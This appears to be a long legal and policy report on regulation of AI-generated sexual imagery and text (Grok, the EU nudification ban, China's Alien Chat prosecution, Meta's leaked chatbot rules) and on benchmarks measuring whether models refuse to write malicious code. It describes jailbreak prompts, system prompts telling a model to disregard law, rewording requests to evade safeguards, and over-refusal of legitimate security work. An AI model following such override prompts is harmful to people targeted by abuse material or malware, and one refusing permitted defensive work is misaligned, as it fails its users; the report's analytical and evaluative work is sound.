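On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would have created a broader offence. Developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content would have been a crime, with up to five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Companies would have had to assess the risks and deal with them before releasing a chatbot in Britain.

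For adult users, the offence covered content that promotes terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered content harmful to children, such as pornography or encouragement of suicide and eating disorders. On that description, it would not have covered most of what Grok did in January, when adults asked for sexualised pictures of other adults.

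The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The law Parliament passed gives it the power to do so, and Osborne Clarke's summary of the new offences does not mention the Lords' proposal, so the House of Commons probably rejected that proposal.

There was a good case for the government's choice, because even a careful provider's model will sometimes produce something on the Lords' list. If one bad answer were enough for a conviction, every provider would be guilty. Otherwise, a jury would have to decide how many bad answers were too many, with no accepted standard. A regulator can set such a standard in a code of practice, revise it as models change, and order improvements before it imposes a fine.

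But prison frightens executives more than a fine their company will pay, and a criminal offence could have applied without further regulations. Nearly nine months after the Lords voted, the government was only beginning to consult on its alternative, a delay the Lords could reasonably have predicted.

### The European Union's investigation and ban

The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), X had to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of illegal content and harm related to gender-based violence. It also had to send the Commission a risk report before launching any function that would critically affect those risks.

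Because of the second duty, X could be in breach even if it had removed every illegal picture within an hour. The Commission can ask what X did in December, before it let users edit each other's photographs. As in Britain, though, the case concerns X's responsibility as a platform and does not directly address whether a company may offer a tool that makes such pictures.

The EU amended its AI Act to ban nudification apps. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did not include a ban, and that the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

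*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new articles. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. They also cover systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban by offering a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and allow the provider to correct misuse that it has observed or that others have reported.

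The word "reproducible" should protect careful providers from liability for rare accidents, such as a forbidden picture that one user in a million gets by luck and nobody can get again. If a few plain words produce such a picture most of the time, the outcome is clearly reproducible. Many cases will fall in between, like a jailbreak prompt that works once in fifty attempts and that thousands of people share.

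A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements does not break the ban, even if the generator once produces a nude picture by accident. The AI Act also does not count people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal reasons. Someone who uses AI at home to undress a neighbour in a photograph will therefore usually have to answer under national criminal law, which the new ban leaves in place.

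### Which Grok images the ban would cover

Much of what Grok posted in January would fall outside the ban. The explanatory notes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) limit the ban to pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, and expressly exclude partly nude pictures that do neither. An edit that puts a stranger in an ordinary bikini would normally be lawful under this rule, even if she found it humiliating. The count of about 3 million sexualised images used a broad definition, so it is a poor guide to how many would have broken the ban.

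Grok's website and app produced more explicit pictures, but Ofcom could not investigate their private use. The ban covers private use because it applies to the tool whether or not anyone publishes the result. It cannot apply to pictures that Grok made before December, but xAI now risks a fine if it still offers a system that readily makes such pictures of real people.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. A small firm that sells an undressing app and has a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000. The lower limit helps protect start-ups from ruinous fines, but some of the worst offenders may face fairly small ones as a result.

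### Objections to the European ban

The ban's articles do not define "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The explanatory notes give examples, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and ways for people to report misuse, but ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) points out that these are not a complete checklist. A company could adopt several of them and still not know whether it had done enough.

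Under the notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways of getting around them. A regulator can therefore compare one provider with its competitors, as Reuters did when it tested Grok and its rivals on similar requests. Those requests did not involve nudity, but the same comparison would work for requests that did. A fixed list of required measures would be easier to follow, but people would soon learn how to defeat them.

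Vagueness is a more serious problem for developers of open-weight models, who have little control over downloaded copies. The notes allow regulators to consider how a company released its system when they judge what corrections are reasonable, but they don't specify how much a developer must do before release to make up for having little control afterward.

Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's and digital rights, objected that the victim must be identifiable, which sets a higher threshold for protection (quoted by ComplexDiscovery). A woman may recognise her own body in a picture when a regulator cannot, and she may have to reveal who she is to prove it. Lawmakers reply that the ban restricts freedom of expression, so they limited it to realistic depictions of identifiable people. That limit is sensible for pictures of invented adults, who cannot be humiliated, but it is harder to justify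 when someone has cropped out a real person's face. The articles do not require an identifiable victim for CSAM.

Enforcement may be the larger difficulty. When the Parliament voted in June, only eight of the 27 member states had chosen the authorities that would police the ban. This matters less for Grok, because the amended AI Act makes the Commission responsible for AI systems inside very large platforms, such as X. The Commission also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Small undressing apps that run on someone else's model are more likely to fall to national authorities, so a country that hasn't chosen its authority may have nobody to stop them.

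### The Take It Down Act and the California investigation

In the United States, Congress had acted before the Grok images appeared. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a child.

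The Act also requires platforms that mainly carry content from users to let people report such images, to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 19 May 2026. X has to meet them whether a user or Grok's account posted the picture.

Like the original British Act, the American law deals mainly with publication. A person who makes a sexual fake and keeps it does not commit the new crime, and a private chatbot is probably not a platform the law covers. The law applies only to nudity and sexual acts, so it also leaves out most pictures of people in swimwear.

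The criminal offence is awkward to apply to Grok's public posts, because the user asked for the picture but Grok's account published it. A prosecutor could argue that the user knowingly caused the publication. It would be harder to convict xAI, because the prosecutor would have to show that the company knowingly published an image that none of its staff had seen. The removal duty avoids this difficulty, since the platform learns about the image through a valid request, which starts the 48-hour deadline.

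On 14 January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into whether xAI had broken state law by allowing Grok to produce these images. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. The investigation covers both xAI's part in making the images and their spread on X. Oregon and Virginia are pursuing much the same question in court through their lawsuits from November.

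## Sexual text from chatbots and the prosecution of an app's developers

The Take It Down Act and most of the laws that followed the Grok images deal with pictures. Whether sexual text from a chatbot is lawful depends mainly on older rules about obscenity, child protection and harassment. These rules differ so much between countries that developers can be imprisoned in one country for a service that another allows.

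### Lawful and unlawful sexual text

In the United States, erotic writing for adults is usually lawful. The Supreme Court held in Kaplan v. California (1973) that words alone can be obscene, but a prosecutor must show, among other things, that the work lacks serious value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from that December, but the company postponed the launch.

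China makes it a crime to produce, sell or distribute obscene material for profit, even if every customer is an adult. According to *中國首例使用 AI 撰寫色情小說牟利案件*, a court in Hubei province sentenced a writer surnamed Ke to ten months in prison for selling dozens of erotic novels written with AI, which had earned Ke about 20,000 yuan. Responsibility was easy to assign because Ke had requested the text, published it and taken the money.

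A chat with a companion bot involves only one person, so consent depends on whether the user is an adult who wants that kind of answer. If the user is a child, the conversation can harm them even if the words are mild. Another problem is adults asking the bot to play a child. Fortune China's *AI大模型刺激儿童色情业发展* (2024) described a site, Chub AI, that offered sexual role-play with characters presented as minors. Some people defended such services as a relatively harmless outlet, but experts warned that they could endanger real children.

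American federal law defines child pornography as visual material, so text about an invented child falls under the law on obscenity instead. Even for images, the law protects some private possession. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment covers possessing AI-generated abuse images in which "no real child appears", though the judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law, as YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) reported. That helps a person who keeps such images more than a company that supplies them. In Germany, companies can face prosecution if they tolerate the use of their AI to make child sexual abuse material, according to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*

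Sexual text about a real adult usually falls outside the new offences on intimate images, so the victim has to rely on laws against threats, harassment or defamation, as Karin Keller-Sutter did after Grok generated insults about her.

### Alien Chat and its instructions

Alien Chat was a Chinese companion app whose members talked with AI characters. Its developers advertised it as a source of intimacy and emotional support for young people. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that it launched in May 2023 and reached the main app stores a month later. By April 2024 it had more than 116,000 users, of whom 24,000 paid, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. Users then reported it to the authorities. Police arrested its two main developers, whom most reports call by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, and the app closed.

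Wang and Li were deployers who connected their app to a foreign language model, which they had not built, and wrote the system prompts. According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), these prompts allowed explicit sexual content and stated that the model need not be bound by morality, ethics or law. The Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai took this wording as evidence of the developers' intent.

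The developers also ranked the most popular characters and rewarded the people who wrote them. Their review process covered only the characters' background descriptions, and nobody checked users' messages or the model's replies.

In September 2025 the court convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to a year and a half.

### How many chats were obscene

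The main evidence about the output came from a random sample of 150 paying users. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the newspaper 扬子晚报, gives the results from the trial judgment. The police classed 3,618 of these users' 12,495 chats (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the users (94%) had at least one obscene chat.

The finding that 29% of chats were obscene is stronger evidence than the finding that 94% of sampled users had at least one obscene chat. The sampled users had about 83 chats each, and if 29% of chats were obscene, almost anyone with that many would have at least one. It is also hard to dismiss more than a quarter of chats as rare failures of a safeguard. But the 29% covers only paying users, who were about a fifth of the total and may have wanted sexual conversations more than other users did. The police who investigated the app also classified the chats.

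Neither percentage shows who steered the conversations towards sex. Zhang reports that, according to users' testimony, the obscene chats had involved active prompting.

### Whether the developers produced the text

The court called the developers producers because it found that the model would not have kept generating obscene text without their repeated changes to the system prompts. It also found that they had made the changes so that sexual conversations would run more smoothly. The court cited China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, which make providers of such services responsible for the content as its producers.

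South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disputed that Wang had intended the chatbot to write pornography or had caused it to do so. Zhou argued that Wang had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that foreign models of that period tended to write pornographic answers anyway. Zhou said technical experts supported this point. Zhou also argued that the chats were private, that users had led them towards sexual content, and that people at a small start-up should not go to prison over a model that someone else had developed. Zhou thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been enough.

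For the appeal, Zhou asked for an experiment to test whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. That standard is too strict, because a system prompt can make obscene answers much more common without guaranteeing them, just as assigned personas made ChatGPT more toxic. A fairer experiment would run the same requests through the same model with and without the developers' changes and compare how often the answers were obscene.

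If the two rates were similar, the developers would have failed to stop the model from writing obscene text rather than caused it to. They would still have broken the interim measures, which require providers to correct such output, but it would be much harder to call them the producers of the text. This result is unlikely because the prompts told the model to disregard the law, and someone who only wants livelier conversation has no obvious reason to do that.

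Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers only supply a tool and at most help users to generate pornography. Since prosecutors had not charged the users, he questioned whether it made sense to punish their helpers. His objection would be strong if a company had supplied a general-purpose model and a user had used prompts to get erotica from it, but it is weaker against developers who instructed the model in advance to write erotica and charged for access.

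### From "disseminating" to "producing", and then both

The Chinese authorities had trouble deciding which crime this was. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, lists the offences named at each stage of Wang's case.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open a case on the app | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit; illegal use of information networks |
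| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene materials for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene materials for profit |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Appeal court convicts, 3 December 2026 | Producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit |

Disseminating usually means spreading existing material to other people, but the model wrote each of these texts at a user's request, and only that user received it. The trial court accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination and convicted the developers of producing the texts instead. It said that the number of texts, the number of members and the income were all far above the threshold for a crime.

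The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the appeal in January 2026 to consider expert evidence on the technology, and held another hearing in May. On 3 December it left the sentences unchanged but added dissemination to the offence. Its verdict is final. 刘's report does not give the court's reasons. The judges may have thought that supplying obscene text to thousands of paying members spreads it, even if no two members see the same text. Xu Hao, a lawyer at Beijing Jingsh Law Firm, had similarly told Cao after the trial that one-on-one chats may look private but the model and the platform behind them are public.

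Privacy still matters to how much harm the developers did, because a private erotic chat does not reach an unwilling reader or humiliate a real person, as many of Grok's public posts did. The best argument for a severe sentence would be that children were using the app. Xu mentioned the risk to minors, but the reported findings do not include how many of the sampled users were under 18. Without that figure, a four-year sentence seems harsh for text that most readers had apparently asked for.

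### A similar case with images

A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, used much the same reasoning about a service that made both text and images. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), describes how a programmer surnamed Zheng, formerly at a large games company, built the service with five others and opened it on an overseas platform in January 2025. They had rewritten system prompts to get past a model's restrictions. Users chose a character, chatted with it, and spent credits on pictures.

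The service made more than 370,000 still images and took in about $24,000. Investigators sampled 12,500 images, and more than 9,000 were obscene. The court gave the six sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

The defendants argued that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over what the model produced. This answer is better than denying that users had any influence, because both users and developers can cause an output, and the developers' contribution affects every customer.

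Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, said that when sentencing, courts should discount inflated totals and distinguish closed conversations from public distribution. AI can make thousands of items with little effort. Without these adjustments, courts using a sentencing scale designed for people who copied discs or ran websites would treat almost any successful chatbot as a large pornography business.

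Chinese courts do not hold developers responsible for everything a model writes. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that a developer was not automatically liable when its model made up information, and that the user had to show fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. That civil ruling is consistent with the criminal verdict in the Alien Chat case, where the trial court faulted the developers for their instructions and for failing to check the output.

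Chinese companies have become more cautious since the arrests. Some developers had lengthened their lists of blocked words and invited users to test their filters, according to a Beijing News report cited by the South China Morning Post. Standards introduced in November 2025 require filters against illegal content and refusal of requests clearly meant to produce it. Separate rules for human-like companion services took effect on 15 July 2026 (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). Wang Xiaohua, a law professor in Shanghai, wanted companion apps to control their prompt settings during development (Cao, 2026, *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*). This would apply the check to a few lines of text that affect every chat and that a person can easily read.

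### Meta's rule on romantic talk with children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters passage quoted by Willison (2025), the document was more than 200 pages long and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

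One section of the document covered users who described themselves as children. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* quotes the section's rule that it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document also listed as acceptable a sample answer that praised a child's body. It said that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

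That note is a weak defence. If the rules class a romantic answer to a child as acceptable, reviewers who follow them will not mark it as a failure, so training will do little to discourage similar answers. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots actually talked to children this way.

The rule could affect a child's chat without anyone at Meta seeing the chat, but people at the company had approved the rule and the examples of what it allowed. Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025) reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had signed off on the document. The document was long, so some of them may not have read every example. That would reduce their personal blame, but it would not excuse the company much, because such approval is meant to catch this kind of rule.

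Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the disputed passages after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that several departments had approved the passages, which made them company policy even if they contradicted what Meta announced in public.

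Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the material itself. Meta was producing the material, so it could not say, as it might about a stranger's message to a child, that it had failed to notice what someone else wrote.

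The developers of Alien Chat told their model to write sexual text, while Meta only told its staff to accept romantic answers. But most of Alien Chat's users apparently wanted such text, and Meta's rule concerned children, who cannot meaningfully consent. If blame depends on the likely harm as well as on how actively someone encouraged the output, the people who approved Meta's rule are not clearly less to blame than Wang and Li.

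It is much harder to find the individuals responsible at a company of Meta's size. Prosecutors could connect two developers to a small app's prompts, but many people contributed to Meta's rules, which passed through several departments. On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complaining that the company had retracted the rules only after they became public, and demanded that it preserve all relevant records. Drafts, comments and approvals could show who proposed each rule, who objected and who allowed it to remain.

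## Tests of whether models refuse to write malicious code

Reading a program often won't show whether it is malicious, whereas the police could classify Alien Chat's conversations as obscene by reading them. The same code can serve an attacker or a defender. A company's security staff may run a program that tries common passwords on every account to find employees who need better ones, and a thief may run the same program to break in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how a piece of malware stays on a computer. A defender asks it in order to remove the malware, but an attacker can ask it in the same words.

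A harmful program can consist of ordinary parts, such as file encryption, which both ransomware and backup programs use. If a user asks for the parts in separate messages, the model has little reason to refuse any single request.

Refusals can also depend on details that have little to do with the user's purpose. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), a small coding model refused about 73% of the requests in one set and 5% in another. Both sets had the same instructions and the same type of security flaw, and differed only in the surrounding material.

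### How researchers build and score the tests

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public prompt collections, released between 2023 and 2025, that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. It excludes tests of whether a model accidentally writes insecure code for an honest programmer.

The largest test collection has 12,662 prompts and the smallest about a hundred. Some researchers wrote their prompts by hand, some worked backwards from malicious programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and others had language models generate them. MalwareBench (2025) combines 320 requests with eleven kinds of jailbreak prompt to make 3,520. On average, the 29 models tested rejected 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of those combined with jailbreak prompts. Another collection, MOCHA, spreads a malicious task over several messages. One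 small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, refused these about 54 percentage points less often.

Researchers may also score the answers differently, by searching for stock phrases of refusal, having a language model grade each answer, or running the code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes two tests of security agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools over many steps. One test counts a refusal only when the attempt has failed, while the other counts any refusal along the way, even if the agent later solves the task. The same behaviour could therefore produce different refusal rates.

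None of the thirteen teams reported how often independent graders agreed about which answers were refusals. MalwareBench did compare automatic grades with experts' labels on 300 answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the experts about 80% of the time. When a grader is wrong one time in five, a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

### How the mix of prompts changes the result

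Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) published *RMCBench*, the first set of prompts designed specifically to measure how well models resist requests for malicious code. They gave its 473 prompts to 11 models, all of them now old. Of the prompts, 282 described the malicious code they wanted in words, and the other 191 supplied malicious code for the model to complete or translate into another programming language. The models refused 40.36% of the requests without code and 11.52% of those with it, or 28.71% overall.

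Wording also made a large difference. The models refused 60.80% of requests that contained an openly malicious term, but only 28.43% of those that described what the program should do without using such a term. Adding a jailbreak prompt to the requests without a malicious term raised the average refusal rate to 36.18%, perhaps because some models detected the jailbreak. The jailbreak prompts, most of which had been written for ChatGPT, worked well on GPT-3.5, which refused only 4% of these requests.

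The overall figure depends heavily on how many prompts of each kind the researchers happened to include. If *w* is the share of worded requests, the overall refusal rate is

R = w × (rate for worded requests) + (1 − w) × (rate for requests with code)

About 60% of the requests in RMCBench are made only in words, and the other 40% include code. The last two columns of the table show the overall refusal rate for that mix, and what it would be with 30% words and 70% code if the refusal rate for each type stayed the same.

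| | Asked in words | Given code | 60/40 mix | 30/70 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 40.36% | 11.52% | 29% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 65.96% | 12.04% | 44% | 28% |
| MPT-7B | 44.33% | 33.51% | 40% | 37% |

The average falls by nearly a third with no change in any model. The mix of requests can also reverse a ranking. DeepSeek-Coder looks safer than MPT with RMCBench's prompts, but MPT would look clearly safer if 70% of the requests came with code.

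The low refusal rate for requests with code is also less alarming than it looks. Chen and colleagues counted any completion as a failure, even if the lines the model added were harmless, because the finished program was malicious. The user already had most of that program, and in the translation tasks, all of it.

GPT-4 graded all 5,203 answers. Two of the researchers checked 269 of its labels and agreed with 237, or 88%. The paper gives a weighted accuracy of 96.2%. Most disagreements were about incomplete or irrelevant answers that GPT-4 had labelled harmful. The refusal rate is more reliable than you would expect from the 88% agreement, because the researchers confirmed 60 of the 65 refusals that GPT-4 had identified.

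### Separating working code from security knowledge

Many collections of test prompts mix requests for a malicious program with requests for an explanation of how such programs work. A model that writes the program but refuses to explain it could get the same score as one that explains it but refuses to write it. Young and Moody (2026) separated the two kinds of request in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, starting with 3,133 prompts from four earlier collections, including RMCBench. They asked five language models from five companies whether each prompt requested working code or information in ordinary language, and used the label that at least three of the models chose. After final cleaning, they released 1,554 requests for code, along with 388 requests for harmful knowledge for comparison.

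They measured the judges' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is how often two judges agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. All five judges gave usable labels to 2,488 prompts. They were unanimous on 2,170, split four to one on 194, and split three to two on 124. Five judges make ten pairs, of which ten, six and four agree in these three cases, so

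Pₒ = (2,170 × 1 + 194 × 0.6 + 124 × 0.4) ÷ 2,488 ≈ 0.939

The judges would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.876, and values above 0.81 are usually called "almost perfect" agreement. The calculation leaves out the 645 prompts for which at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. Kappa was lower, at 0.775, for prompts from CySecBench, the collection with the most borderline requests.

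Five language models can agree closely and still make the same mistake, and Young and Moody did not compare the models' labels with those of human judges. The task was fairly easy, though, and a later test with other judges gave similar results. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) enlarged the collection to 6,675 prompts from eight sources and replaced the whole panel. The new panel's labels matched the old panel's for 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both had seen. The kappa among the new judges was 0.767 for the larger collection.

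The labels record what kind of answer a prompt requests, but not how dangerous the answer would be. A detailed explanation of an unpatched flaw in widely used software could do more damage than a crude virus. The enlarged collection also includes 1,377 innocent-looking requests that had led models to put links to scam sites in their code. A model should normally respond to such a request by writing the program without the link. If it refused, it would score well on a refusal test but be useless to an honest programmer.

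### What newer models refuse

In their review, Young and Moody mention their own unpublished test of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations, but considerably fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If working code is usually more dangerous than an explanation, the models refused the more dangerous requests less often. Safety training may have concentrated on harmful questions in ordinary language.

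Another of the thirteen collections, CIRCLE, tested commercial models from 2025 that can run the code they write. It asked them to run programs that use up a computer's memory, processing power or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of these requests and its GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. These rates are very low, but the programs would have run on the provider's system rather than a victim's, and half the requests had a plausible innocent purpose.

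Providers report better results for their 2026 models, such as a 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, but they used different tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1, refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with legitimate security work. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

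### How often models refuse legitimate security work

Campbell and colleagues measured needless refusals with 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

| Task | Requests refused |
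|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

These rates include vague answers that left out practical details, so outright refusals were less common.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were defenders or had permission, and 11.6% of requests without such statements. Differences between the tasks could explain part of that gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements probably caused much of the difference.

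Refusing requests from people who say they are security researchers irritates defenders, but it has some basis because attackers make the same claim. A provider that verified its customers' identities and employers would have better evidence than the user's own claim.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals favour attackers, who can switch to a model without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the one their employer approves. This argument is strong when the alternatives are about as good as the model that refuses, but weaker when that model is much better at finding and exploiting flaws than anything else the attacker can get.

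Filters on newer models have similar drawbacks. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5, it added a cybersecurity filter that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor, a company that runs its own tests of professional work, found that Fable 5 then scored 54.8% in software engineering, about ten points lower than at its launch in June. Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost roughly half its lead over the older model.

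### Whether the code works

A model that agrees to write malware may still produce something useless, so Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked in *RedCode* what happened after a model complied. In one part of the study, they gave coding agents 4,050 risky tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code could not damage anything else. A script then checked the result, for instance by looking for a file that the agent had been told to delete. The script could record a refusal, a failed attempt or a success without using another model to judge the outcome.

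RedCode's agents refused risky tasks less often when the researchers described the tasks in ordinary language than when they supplied the code. RMCBench found the opposite, but its models only had to write code, while RedCode's agents also had to run it. Neither way of asking is therefore safer in general.

In another part of the study, Guo and colleagues asked models for 160 malicious programs. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each program contained everything requested, a compiler to check whether it would run, and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, to check whether any flagged it. The table shows results for models that could test and revise their code.

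| Model | Refused | Judged complete and correct | Flagged by antivirus software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 32.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.3% | 66.9% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3% | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 75.3% | 1.3% |

Mistral-7B never refused, but antivirus software flagged only two of its programs, compared with nine of GPT-4's. Guo and colleagues inferred from the low detection rates that the models' malware was much less malicious than what people write. That is probably part of the explanation, but antivirus software can also miss a dangerous program because it is new. GPT-4's judgements of the programs are uncertain too, especially since it wrote some of them.

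JAWS-Bench, from 2025, also separates agreeing to a request from producing a program that runs. In one of its tests, agents accepted 61% of malicious requests on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. Even a program that runs may not do what the attacker wanted.

Two models with the same refusal rate can pose very different levels of danger if one is more skilled. According to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts to find and exploit software flaws, and Claude Mythos 5 in 88.4%. If both refused 95 of 100 malicious requests and had these success rates on the other five, Opus 4.8 would succeed 0.44 times on average and Mythos 5 about 4.4 times.

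### Whether the model gave the attacker anything new

Even working malware may add little to what an attacker could already do. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic used the term "uplift" for help in causing serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. A refusal test counts an answer as the same failure whether it saves an experienced criminal an afternoon on a routine program or gives someone who cannot program a tool they could not get before.

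Chen and colleagues based RMCBench's prompts on malicious code from 392 public GitHub repositories, so anyone who knew where to look could have downloaded much the same programs. A chatbot could still help a beginner choose a program, adapt it and fix its errors, but a single request and answer would reveal little of that help.

To measure uplift, researchers would have to give people of different abilities the same tasks, let some use the model and others only ordinary sources, and compare how many succeeded. Meta's CyberSecEval 3, another collection in the review, has a part on how much a model helps human attackers, but Young and Moody left that part out because it does not measure refusal.

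## Malware made with chatbots and who was held responsible for it

Criminal cases give some idea of what chatbots add to attackers' abilities, though none is a controlled comparison. They also show whom the authorities pursue. On 25 October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of creating a computer virus with generative AI and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. This was reportedly Japan's first conviction for a crime involving generative AI (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*).

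### The case against Ryuki Hayashi

The virus was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Prosecutors alleged that around 31 March 2023 Hayashi created source code for a program that encrypted files and displayed a demand for cryptocurrency, according to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). He had no background in IT. The police believed he had combined malware designs from free AI tools, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, and prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he kept rewording his requests until he got past the safeguards. He told a news agency that the code took him less than six hours.

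The police did not think Hayashi had ever used the program, according to La Nación (2024). They did not need to find a victim, because making the program was itself the crime. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) describes the suspected offence as making electronic records "containing unauthorised commands". Hayashi left little doubt about the program's purpose when he admitted that he wanted to "earn easy money" and had thought he "could do anything" with AI. The judge called his motives "selfish". Hayashi had also bought SIM cards in other people's names, so his sentence may not have been for the malware alone.

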